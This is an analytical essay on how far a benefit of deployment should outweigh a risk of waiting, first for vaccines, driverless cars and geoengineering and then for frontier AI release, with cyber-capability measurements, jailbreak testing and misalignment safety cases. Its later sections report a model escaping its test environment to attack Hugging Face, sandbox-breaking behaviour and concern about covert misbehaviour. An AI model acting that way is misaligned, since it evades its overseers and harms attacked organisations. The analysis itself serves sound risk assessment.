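For people in their twenties, the vaccine prevented two admissions for every clot it caused at February's infection rate, but fewer than one at March's. The balance changed because infections had fallen by two-thirds, from 6 to 2 per 10,000 people a day, while the vaccine's own risk stayed the same. For people over 40, the benefits were far larger than the harms at all three infection rates.

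British advisers recommended that healthy people under 30 should have a vaccine other than AstraZeneca's where possible. The Week's *The AstraZeneca blood clot risk in context* reported that the European Medicines Agency set no age limit, and that infection was then more common in the rest of Europe than in Britain. Regulators could therefore agree on the risk of clots and still give different advice.

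The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) reports that British infections had fallen to 0.6 per 10,000 by the end of April. Scaling the April table to that rate gives 0.8 admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their thirties, the same as the number of clots. The age at which prevented admissions equalled clots had therefore risen by several years in about a month.

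The result also depends on how long a period the charts cover. As the Winton Centre points out, the clot risk comes once, at vaccination, but the protection continues. If infections had stayed at March's level, the benefit for people in their twenties would have equalled the harm after about 22 weeks, but the charts covered only 16.

The Winton Centre also distinguished between refusing the vaccine and waiting for another. Suppose an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk were four weeks away. At the medium infection rate, waiting for it would add about 0.6 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties and prevent 1.1 clots. Waiting would be their best choice, even though getting the AstraZeneca vaccine immediately would be better than getting none. For people in their thirties, waiting would add 2.0 admissions per 100,000 and prevent 0.8 clots, so immediate vaccination would be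 better.

These comparisons treat an intensive-care admission and a clot as equally bad. The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021) explains that the Winton Centre chose admissions because it thought the two would feel similarly serious. The charts leave out long COVID, less severe hospital cases and the protection of other people, all of which would favor vaccination. The government's vaccine advisers, the JCVI (2021), also warned that the clot rates were uncertain because there had been so few cases. Any of these could have changed the answer for people in their twenties, for whom the margin was narrow, but not for people in their sixties.

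### Driverless cars

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how many more people would die if regulators allowed driverless cars only once they were 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver, rather than once they were 10 percent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates the deaths that follow from a user's assumptions about driverless cars. The model starts with the growth in traffic and the safety of ordinary cars. Users then choose when driverless cars arrive, how quickly they replace other cars, how much extra travel they encourage and how fast they improve. Kalra and Groves stress that the model does not predict any of these.

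RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares introducing autonomous cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. If cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and become about 90 percent safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, they save 580,000. The later cars spread faster but have much less time to replace human drivers. Across 500 scenarios, early introduction saved more lives over the short term in most cases and over the long term in all of them.

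This result depends largely on two assumptions. The cars are safer than the average driver from the first day, so introducing them does not increase total deaths unless they greatly increase travel. They also learn from driving, so they improve faster in use than in testing. In Binder's model a developer waits in order to make deployment safer, but in RAND's model the cars become safer mainly through deployment. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could roughly match early introduction if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they considered such improvement implausible.

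The first assumption is very hard to check. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a rate of about one death per 74 million miles on American roads. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 220 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than average. A fleet that was 10 percent safer would need about 20 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this with the same confidence. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each.

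RAND's press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research which found that proving the cars safe by road testing would take decades or longer. A regulator that adopted the 10 percent rule would therefore have to act before anyone could confirm that a car met it. Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, but it isn't clear how well they predict deaths.

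Even with enough miles, the comparison could be unfair. A new robotaxi may drive in good weather on city streets, while the average for human drivers includes snow, drunk drivers and old cars. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which a safety feature such as automatic braking hides the harm the computer driver does. In one analysis they cite, crash rates were 11 percent higher with an automation feature on than with it off, although the cars were still much safer than the average American vehicle.

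One could still object to the cars even if they clearly reduced total deaths, because they might make passengers safer but pedestrians, who never chose to take part, less safe. A European Commission report recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if the total falls. Early deployment can also move risk from future road users to present ones, if people today bear the dangers of an immature system so that it can learn. RAND's totals do not show these transfers because they give each life the same weight.

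The cars in a self-driving fleet also share software, so they can all fail at the same moment, which human drivers seldom do. A bad update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could cause many crashes at once, so an average crash rate from normal conditions may understate the danger.

More recently, companies have claimed that their cars have fewer severe crashes than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that the industry has made progress toward fair comparisons, but notes that confirming a reduction in deaths can take years and that each software update makes past data less informative. He also points to cars that have blocked fire trucks or driven past stopped school buses, incidents that injury counts can miss.

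No regulator has used RAND's model to derive a crossover. In 2017, a German ethics commission said that automated driving could justifiably be licensed only if it promised less harm than human driving. One survey that Koopman and Widen cite suggests that the public might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

Kalra thought the right safety threshold for driverless cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths in the long run. If she is right about the backlash, a developer that deploys as soon as the estimated benefits outweigh the risks could delay those benefits. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a robotics company that worked on driverless vehicles,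 and says that he did not influence the report.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most feasible method today is to add sulfur to the stratosphere. The danger of waiting grows as greenhouse gases accumulate and more people die from heat, but the sulfur would add to air pollution and damage the ozone layer.

In *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality*, Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) applied the past relationship between temperature and deaths in 40 countries to simulated climates in 24,378 regions. They estimated that in a world 2.5 °C warmer than before industrialization, cooling by 1 °C with solar geoengineering would prevent about 400,000 deaths a year in 2080. Their 90 percent interval runs from 1.2 million additional deaths a year to 2.7 million fewer.

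Using an earlier estimate of the harm from pollution and ozone loss, they found that the benefits were about 13 times the direct risks, based on central estimates of about 4 deaths prevented and 0.3 caused per 100,000 people. Yet they put the probability that the benefits exceed the risks at only 61 percent, because cooling could also increase deaths from cold and might not reduce temperature-related deaths overall. The probability that it would reduce them is 65 percent even without counting pollution, so better estimates of the side effects would barely change the 61 percent figure. An AI developer in a similar position that reported only the ratio would make deployment look much safer than it is.

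The estimate also depends on income growth and how people adapt. Cooling by 1 °C prevents 21 deaths per 100,000 if incomes stay at 2015 levels and nobody adapts further to heat, 10 if incomes grow, and 4 if people adapt as well. Air conditioning and other protections would remove much of the hazard that geoengineering is meant to reduce. The starting climate matters too. In a related analysis of a high-emissions future, Keith and Harding found benefits about a hundred times as large as the new risks.

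In a second climate model, which simulates the sulfur instead of simply dimming the sun, the central estimate is a net increase of 2 deaths per 100,000 per degree of cooling in the 2040s and a net reduction of 8 by the end of the century. These estimates suggest that deployment would begin to save lives on balance at some point in between, but the uncertainty intervals at both dates include benefit and harm. A government therefore could not use the model to determine when that point comes, or whether it comes at all.

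The effects would also differ by region. On average, mortality would fall for 65 percent of the world's population and rise for 35 percent. For each degree of cooling, the central estimate is 4 fewer deaths per 100,000 in Delhi and 14 more in Boston. The poorest regions would gain the most, which is an argument for cooling, but it does not give anyone the authority to impose the additional deaths on Boston. No international body has clear authority to choose the planet's temperature, and a government that acted alone would be choosing it for everyone. Where the sulfur went would also matter, because cooling one hemisphere more than the other would shift tropical rainfall.

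These estimates leave out the danger of sudden termination. Sulfur falls out of the stratosphere within a few years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a war or political collapse stopped the program, the warming it had offset would return quickly, and people would have little time to adapt. Deployment would therefore create a hazard that lasted as long as the program did, and the potential harm would grow with the amount of warming offset. Binder's model leaves out this kind of hazard.

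Harding and colleagues call their work a first step and say that a favorable ratio is not enough to justify deployment. They also note that geoengineering could not replace cutting emissions, because emissions cause long-term harms that reflecting sunlight cannot prevent.

### What makes a crossover measurable

Five conditions made the medical comparisons reliable enough to guide decisions. The table shows how far each case meets them.

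| Condition | Aneurysm | Pregnancy | Vaccine | Driverless cars | Geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many crashes, few deaths | No, one planet |
| Measured rates for both risks | Yes | Yes | Infection yes, clots roughly | Only for human drivers | No, simulated |
| Trials of acting now against waiting | Yes | Yes, with few deaths | No | No | No |
| Consent | Yes | Yes, by the mother | Yes | Passengers only | No |
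| The same person bears both risks | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Often not | Often not |

The first three conditions concern measurement. Surgeons could follow thousands of patients with similar aneurysms and count how many died. Trials then removed the main weakness of such counts, that people who have an intervention usually differ from those who wait. In pregnancy, the trials were barely large enough, and the choice of delivery date still depends on how people weigh a rare death against a common inconvenience.

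Consent and a shared risk also matter because a patient who faces both clots and intensive-care admission can decide which to risk, even though nobody can calculate how many clots are as bad as one admission. Bostrom's heart patient can make the same kind of choice. When one group gains and another loses, no individual can resolve the trade-off by choosing for themselves, so someone has to decide whose losses count for more.

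No trial had measured the risk of clots from the vaccine, because at about one case per 100,000 they were too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect. Regulators learned of the clots only after vaccination had begun, and they had to combine figures from different sources. They could still reach a sound decision for most age groups because the benefits far outweighed the risks and monitoring allowed them to revise their advice within weeks.

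Driverless cars could eventually produce good safety measurements, since they drive many similar miles and crashes are easy to count. The main problem is that regulators must decide whether to allow the cars before there have been enough deaths to show whether they are safer. Pedestrians also bear some of the risk without agreeing to it, and more miles of driving won't change that. Geoengineering meets none of the five conditions. A small experiment could show how the sulfur behaves, but not how many people a cooler planet would save.

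An AI release can meet some of the conditions, depending on the harm. Attempts to break into computer systems are common enough to count. A developer that gave access to a flaw-finding model in stages could randomly choose which organizations received it first and compare their losses with those of organizations still waiting. This would be close to the aneurysm trials, though attackers might shift to the unprotected group and make the benefit look larger than it was. The trial would reveal almost nothing about the chance of an attack that cuts off power to a whole country, because one might not happen during the trial. The people who would lose power also would not have agreed to take part.

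## Estimating the risk of delay

To work out how much harm another month of waiting would allow, a developer has to estimate how fast the baseline hazard is growing and what share of it this deployment would remove. For cyberattacks, researchers have measured some of the causes of this growth, but the share that deployment would remove is much harder to measure. The best evidence is on how soon attackers and rivals will reach the same capability.

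### How soon others catch up

Most measurements compare closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag grew to six months.

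Open models may lag closed models by a different amount of time in hacking than in general capability, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking separately in July. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released in February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open models released between January and September 2025.

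Other measurements are similar. Tests by Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, give a lag of 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a newer open model, GLM-5.3, and an index of cyber benchmarks. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap has widened since July.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The estimate's agreement with the measurements is weaker support than it looks, because a rival country's best models may not be open.

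| Source | What it compares | Lag | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Measurement |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months | Measurement |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open and closed models, hacking | 5.7 months | Measurement |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months | Measurement |
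| Gan, on the AI Futures Project | Leading country and closest rival | 4–8 months | Judgment |

The measurements could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot practice on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI adds that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, which would also make the true gap larger. But AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so the gap may be slightly smaller than its figures suggest.

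The lag also depends on the task. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, a result AISI reported in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a test of exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the leading closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The lag to a first success was therefore about three months on the simulated attack, but Kimi K3 had not yet gained full control in the browser test. One success in ten may be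 enough for an attacker who can easily retry, but an attacker who would be caught after a failed attempt needs a more reliable model.

Open models' lag, measured during steady progress, may not hold after a jump. AISI warned that its figures were not a prediction of whether open models would match Mythos Preview's leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* placed that model about seven months ahead of the trend on roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks. If open models stay five months behind the trend, they would match Mythos Preview about a year after it appeared, which fits Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months from June.

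Finally, the time a rival needs to catch up can differ from its lag. A rival six months behind is where the leader was six months ago, but if it advances at half the leader's speed, it needs a year to reach the leader's current position. The AI Futures Project judges that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, which is longer than its lag.

### A defenders' head start

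If a model can help defenders, the time before attackers catch up is also the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in five months, and defenders need four months with the developer's model to repair their systems. If the developer gives them access today, they finish a month early. If it waits one month, they finish just in time, so the wait adds no risk. If it waits three months, they finish in month 7 and are exposed for two months. If the hazard is 2 percent per exposed month, the three-month wait adds a risk of about 4 percent.

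If anyone can download the attackers' model, waiting beyond month 5 adds no further risk, because defenders can start work with that model in month 5 and finish in month 9 whatever the developer does. The risk added by delay is therefore zero in the first month, substantial in the next four, and zero again after that.

This calculation assumes that the release does not help attackers, but it may. Attackers could steal the model or get around its safeguards, and rivals could train their own models on its answers (distillation). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits. If distillation transfers little of what the original model refuses to do, releasing the dangerous functions could help rivals close that gap.

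Even security fixes can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Keeping the developer's model away from attackers would not have prevented this, because the fixes revealed the flaws.

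The table shows how many months defenders would spend exposed if a release shortened the time attackers need to catch up. In the last two columns, attackers catch up a fixed time after release or in month 5, whichever comes first.

| Months the developer waits | Release does not help attackers | Attackers catch up 3 months after release | Attackers catch up 2 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
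| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If attackers catch up three months after release, waiting two months adds no exposure, and waiting three adds one month instead of two. If attackers catch up in only two months, even a three-month wait adds no exposure, and the developer can use that time for safety work. Releasing today would then spare defenders two months of exposure compared with waiting until month 5, down from four. A limited release to trusted defenders is valuable partly because it may keep the developer closer to the first column.

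Uncertainty about when attackers will catch up can also remove the spare month. Suppose the release does not help them, and they are equally likely to catch up in month 3 or month 7. The average is still month 5, but releasing today leaves half a month of expected exposure, and waiting one month raises it to a full month. A developer that planned around the average would wrongly conclude that waiting one month adds no exposure.

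The repair time is harder to estimate than the lag because organizations vary widely in how quickly they act. The example also assumes that repairs don't reduce the danger until all of them are complete. If defenders instead removed a quarter of the danger each month, the three-month wait would add the equivalent of half a month of full exposure rather than two months. The added exposure would be closer to two months if attackers could do most of their damage through the flaws that defenders fix last.

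### Growth in capability and growth in harm

Attackers' tools will keep improving after they catch up. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracked the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months since 2024.

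Leaving out any one model moves AISI's estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger weakness than the choice of models. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, were well above the earlier trend, but the tasks were too easy to show how far.

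AISI reported another large advance in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks at $168.

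A developer who applies the 4.7-month doubling time directly to the baseline hazard is assuming that harm grows as fast as task length. Under that assumption, a hazard of 0.5 percent a year would reach about 3 percent after one year and 17 percent after two. If the hazard doubled only once for every two doublings in task length, it would reach about 1.2 percent after one year and 3 percent after two. The capability tests cannot show which assumption is better.

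The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Zero Energy had automated protection software but no security team. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. This is an expert's judgment about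 real networks, which the test did not measure.

Harm can grow faster than capability if attacks become cheaper. AISI calculated that tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 each with the open model GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more than twice as many attempts with the open model, even though it was no more capable.

Records of real attacks are a more direct test, but few exist. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and suspected Chinese attacks on several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defense contractor that calls for faster investment in AI cyber defense, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest'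 UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

The Hugging Face intrusion came from a model that had escaped its test environment, so it is evidence of danger during development, which a developer does not avoid by withholding a model from the public. Excluding it leaves five attacks or campaigns in a little over a year. Most came in the second half of 2026, which is consistent with a growing hazard, but five cases are far too few to estimate a doubling time. Even if the list were complete, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 a year. The list is also likely to grow as investigators get better at recognizing AI's involvement, whether or not attacks become more common.

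Lambert makes a similar point about a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October. Cryptocurrency companies had suffered many hacks before, so one more is poor evidence that AI has created new harm. Lambert's best guess is that reports of software flaws have risen because more people are working to find and patch them. If so, some of the rise reflects defenders' progress.

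The evidence suggests that the cyber hazard is growing but does not establish how fast. A developer should therefore calculate the crossover for several growth rates, including one at which harm grows much more slowly than capability.

### The share that deployment removes

Even with a perfect forecast of the hazard, we would still need to estimate how much of it a deployment would remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finds software flaws and that attacks using such flaws account for 60 percent of the hazard. Half of the systems at risk belong to organizations with access to the model, and those organizations repair two-thirds of the flaws in time. The deployment then removes 20 percent of the hazard (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67), even though its developer could truthfully say that the model addresses the main cause of attacks.

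The release may also make the remaining attacks more likely. A 10 percent increase in the remaining hazard would reduce the share removed from 20 to 12 percent, and a 25 percent increase would eliminate the benefit. With a hazard of 3 percent a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable deployment risk would be 5.7 percent with no increase in the remaining hazard, 3.5 percent with a 10 percent increase and zero with a 25 percent increase.

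These inputs are all hard to estimate. Fixing widely used software can protect many organizations at once, but it doesn't fix weaknesses in how each organization sets up its own network, such as Zero Energy's misconfigured router. Protecting half of the systems can also remove much less than half of the hazard, because attackers may turn to unprotected organizations.

The estimate also has to allow for what defenders would do without the model. The NCSC advises organizations to take unnecessary services off the internet, replace passwords with passkeys where they can and disconnect old systems that nobody can patch. Haigh notes that these methods already exist. If organizations would adopt them anyway, the protection these methods provide is not a benefit of deployment. The same goes for help that defenders already get from another company's model.

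A developer could roughly estimate the risk of delay by taking a sample of the previous year's serious intrusions and asking investigators whether the model would have found the weakness and whether the victim would have fixed it in time. This estimate would probably be too high, because some attackers would have found another way in. It would still be more informative than the number of flaws the model can find, most of which attackers might never have used.

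### Other catastrophic risks

A much more capable AI might also help prevent pandemics, nuclear wars and other catastrophes. No event that could end civilization has happened, so developers have no measured rate for such events, and the available figures are all judgments.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. He estimated the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and thought each of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

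The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. The median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20 and 9 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups. Ord's category is broader than extinction, but that probably explains only part of the difference between his estimate and theirs.

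Spread evenly over the years, these totals become annual hazards of about 0.18 percent for Ord, 0.08 percent for the specialists and 0.013 percent for the superforecasters. If an AI system would remove all of this risk, and its deployment risk fell by 10 percent a year, the developer should deploy once that deployment risk reaches about 1.8 percent using Ord's estimate, 0.8 percent using the specialists' or 0.13 percent using the superforecasters'. The choice of forecaster changes the threshold by a factor of up to about 14.

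Spreading the risk evenly over the century is a guess. If the annual risk doubled every twenty years, Ord's total for the century would imply a risk of about 0.02 percent a year at the start, roughly a ninth of the even rate. The same total could then justify a much longer wait today, with more urgency later.

These totals also include risks that deployment may not reduce. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, and a developer can count that part as a risk of delay only if its system would protect people from other dangerous AI.

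### Forgone benefits

People also lose a capability's ordinary benefits while they wait. Gan estimates the loss of services in a simulation of an AI company that does safety research before it resumes development. In the version with the smallest loss, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The size of the loss depends heavily on the period measured. Under a more cautious plan, customers lose 13 percent of the value over five years but all of it over the first two. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not convert the lost services into an equivalent amount of risk.

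Delaying a single release deprives people of the new model's improvement over whatever they can already use. In early 2026, the average gap between the best closed and open models on Epoch AI's index was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some users would miss an improvement of that size badly, but they would still have capable AI. In a three-month delay, they would also lose only three months of the improvement, unless some of the benefit depends on acting by a certain date.

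A developer should count each benefit only once. If its estimate of the share of hazard removed already includes the attacks a model would prevent, it cannot add the money those attacks would have cost as a separate benefit.

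## Estimating deployment risk and what waiting buys

To apply Binder's rule, a developer also needs to know the probability that releasing today would cause serious harm, and how fast that probability would fall if the developer waited. AI companies publish a lot of evidence about how dangerous each new model is, but they seldom publish a probability of harm. There is much less evidence on how fast the danger falls, and the most detailed treatment, by Gan, starts from expert judgments.

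### From a model's abilities to the harm it causes

A release causes harm through misuse only if the model can help with an attack, someone who wants to attack has access to it, the safeguards fail, and the attack succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with access to a model try to use it for a serious attack in a year. The safeguards fail for two of them, and the model's help raises each one's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The release then adds 0.1 expected successful attacks a year, or about a 10 percent chance of at least one. This excludes attacks that would have succeeded without the model, which are part of the baseline.

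In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that a regulator or company first set a risk threshold, such as at most a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The regulator or company then works out how reliable the safeguards must be for each level of capability. In the example above, a model that raised attackers' chances by 10 percentage points instead of 5 would stay within that threshold only if safeguards failed for no more than 1 attacker in 100.

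Campos and colleagues suggest using structured surveys of experts to connect test results with real attacks. For example, experts might say which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators use similar step-by-step risk models, but they have long records of component failures to draw on. Campos and colleagues reported that no AI developer had set an explicit threshold of this kind as of February 2025.

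When the danger comes from the model's own behavior, the developer has to ask how often the model acts against its instructions, what systems it can reach, and how often monitoring catches it in time.

### What the model can do

Capability tests supply most of the published evidence. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could find 1,829 already published software flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives its success rate as 89.6 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI reported a result closer to real attacks. Its security model GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Both results show what a model can do when its developer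 runs it, but a less skilled criminal may get less out of it.

Developers cannot build a biological weapon to test how much a model helps, so they use substitute exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes results from one in which expert teams worked on two scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

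Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, and thezvi agreed but asked what result would have changed the company's mind. If nobody specifies that result in advance, evaluators can always call a somewhat better score a modest improvement.

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some and withhold it from others. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, using AI models from mid-2025. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

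These percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. A trial would need more than 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is reasonable evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out an increase large enough to matter when many people try. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training.

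### Who gets access and how often safeguards fail

The same model can have very different deployment risks depending on how the company releases it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organizations have direct access to Mythos. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first and planned to expand access over several weeks. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of r for each form of release.

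Vetting reduces the number of malicious users, but a developer still has to estimate how many remain, including thieves who take over a legitimate customer's account. The system cards describe the access rules but give no such estimate.

Companies test safeguards by trying to defeat them. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. A search that finds nothing only sets an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. But real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each failure and share what works. Once a model is public, they can also make far more attempts than the testers did.

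Risk estimates also depend on whether a company tests the model alone or the whole system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated as a software agent. That test left out the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so the figure overstates the failure rate customers would see. The number of blocked requests does not measure that rate either. Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and said the safeguards were equally robust. If so, most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless.

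A safeguard can pass every test and still fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. If a filter misses 1 percent of the dangerous requests it checks, but 5 percent of dangerous requests never reach it, the overall failure rate is about 6 percent. Correcting the mistake would reduce the risk sixfold in a day, so a short delay to check that safeguards are running may reduce risk more than months of research on better ones.

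How much harm follows is the hardest part to estimate. Developers have a handful of known AI-assisted attacks and a long history of ordinary ones to draw on for hacking, but they have no comparable record for a novel biological weapon and must rely on experts' scenarios.

### Safety cases and verbal ratings

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Whoever writes one breaks the conclusion into claims and defends each one, instead of multiplying probabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

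Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. It defends eight claims to argue that misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not misbehave without Anthropic noticing. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden any misbehavior. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

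The evidence attached to each claim helps outsiders find weak points. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi notes that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

A safety case of this kind does not give a developer a value for r. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks that if it existed, it is "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. These phrases could reasonably mean 1 percent and 70 percent, which leaves a risk of 0.3 percent, or 5 percent and 60 percent, which leaves a risk of 2 percent, almost seven times as high.

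Anthropic's overall ratings are also in words rather than numbers. The table shows them for models it assessed in 2026. The February rating comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, and the April rating from its assessment of Mythos Preview.

| Date | Model | Rating of risk from misalignment or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
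| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

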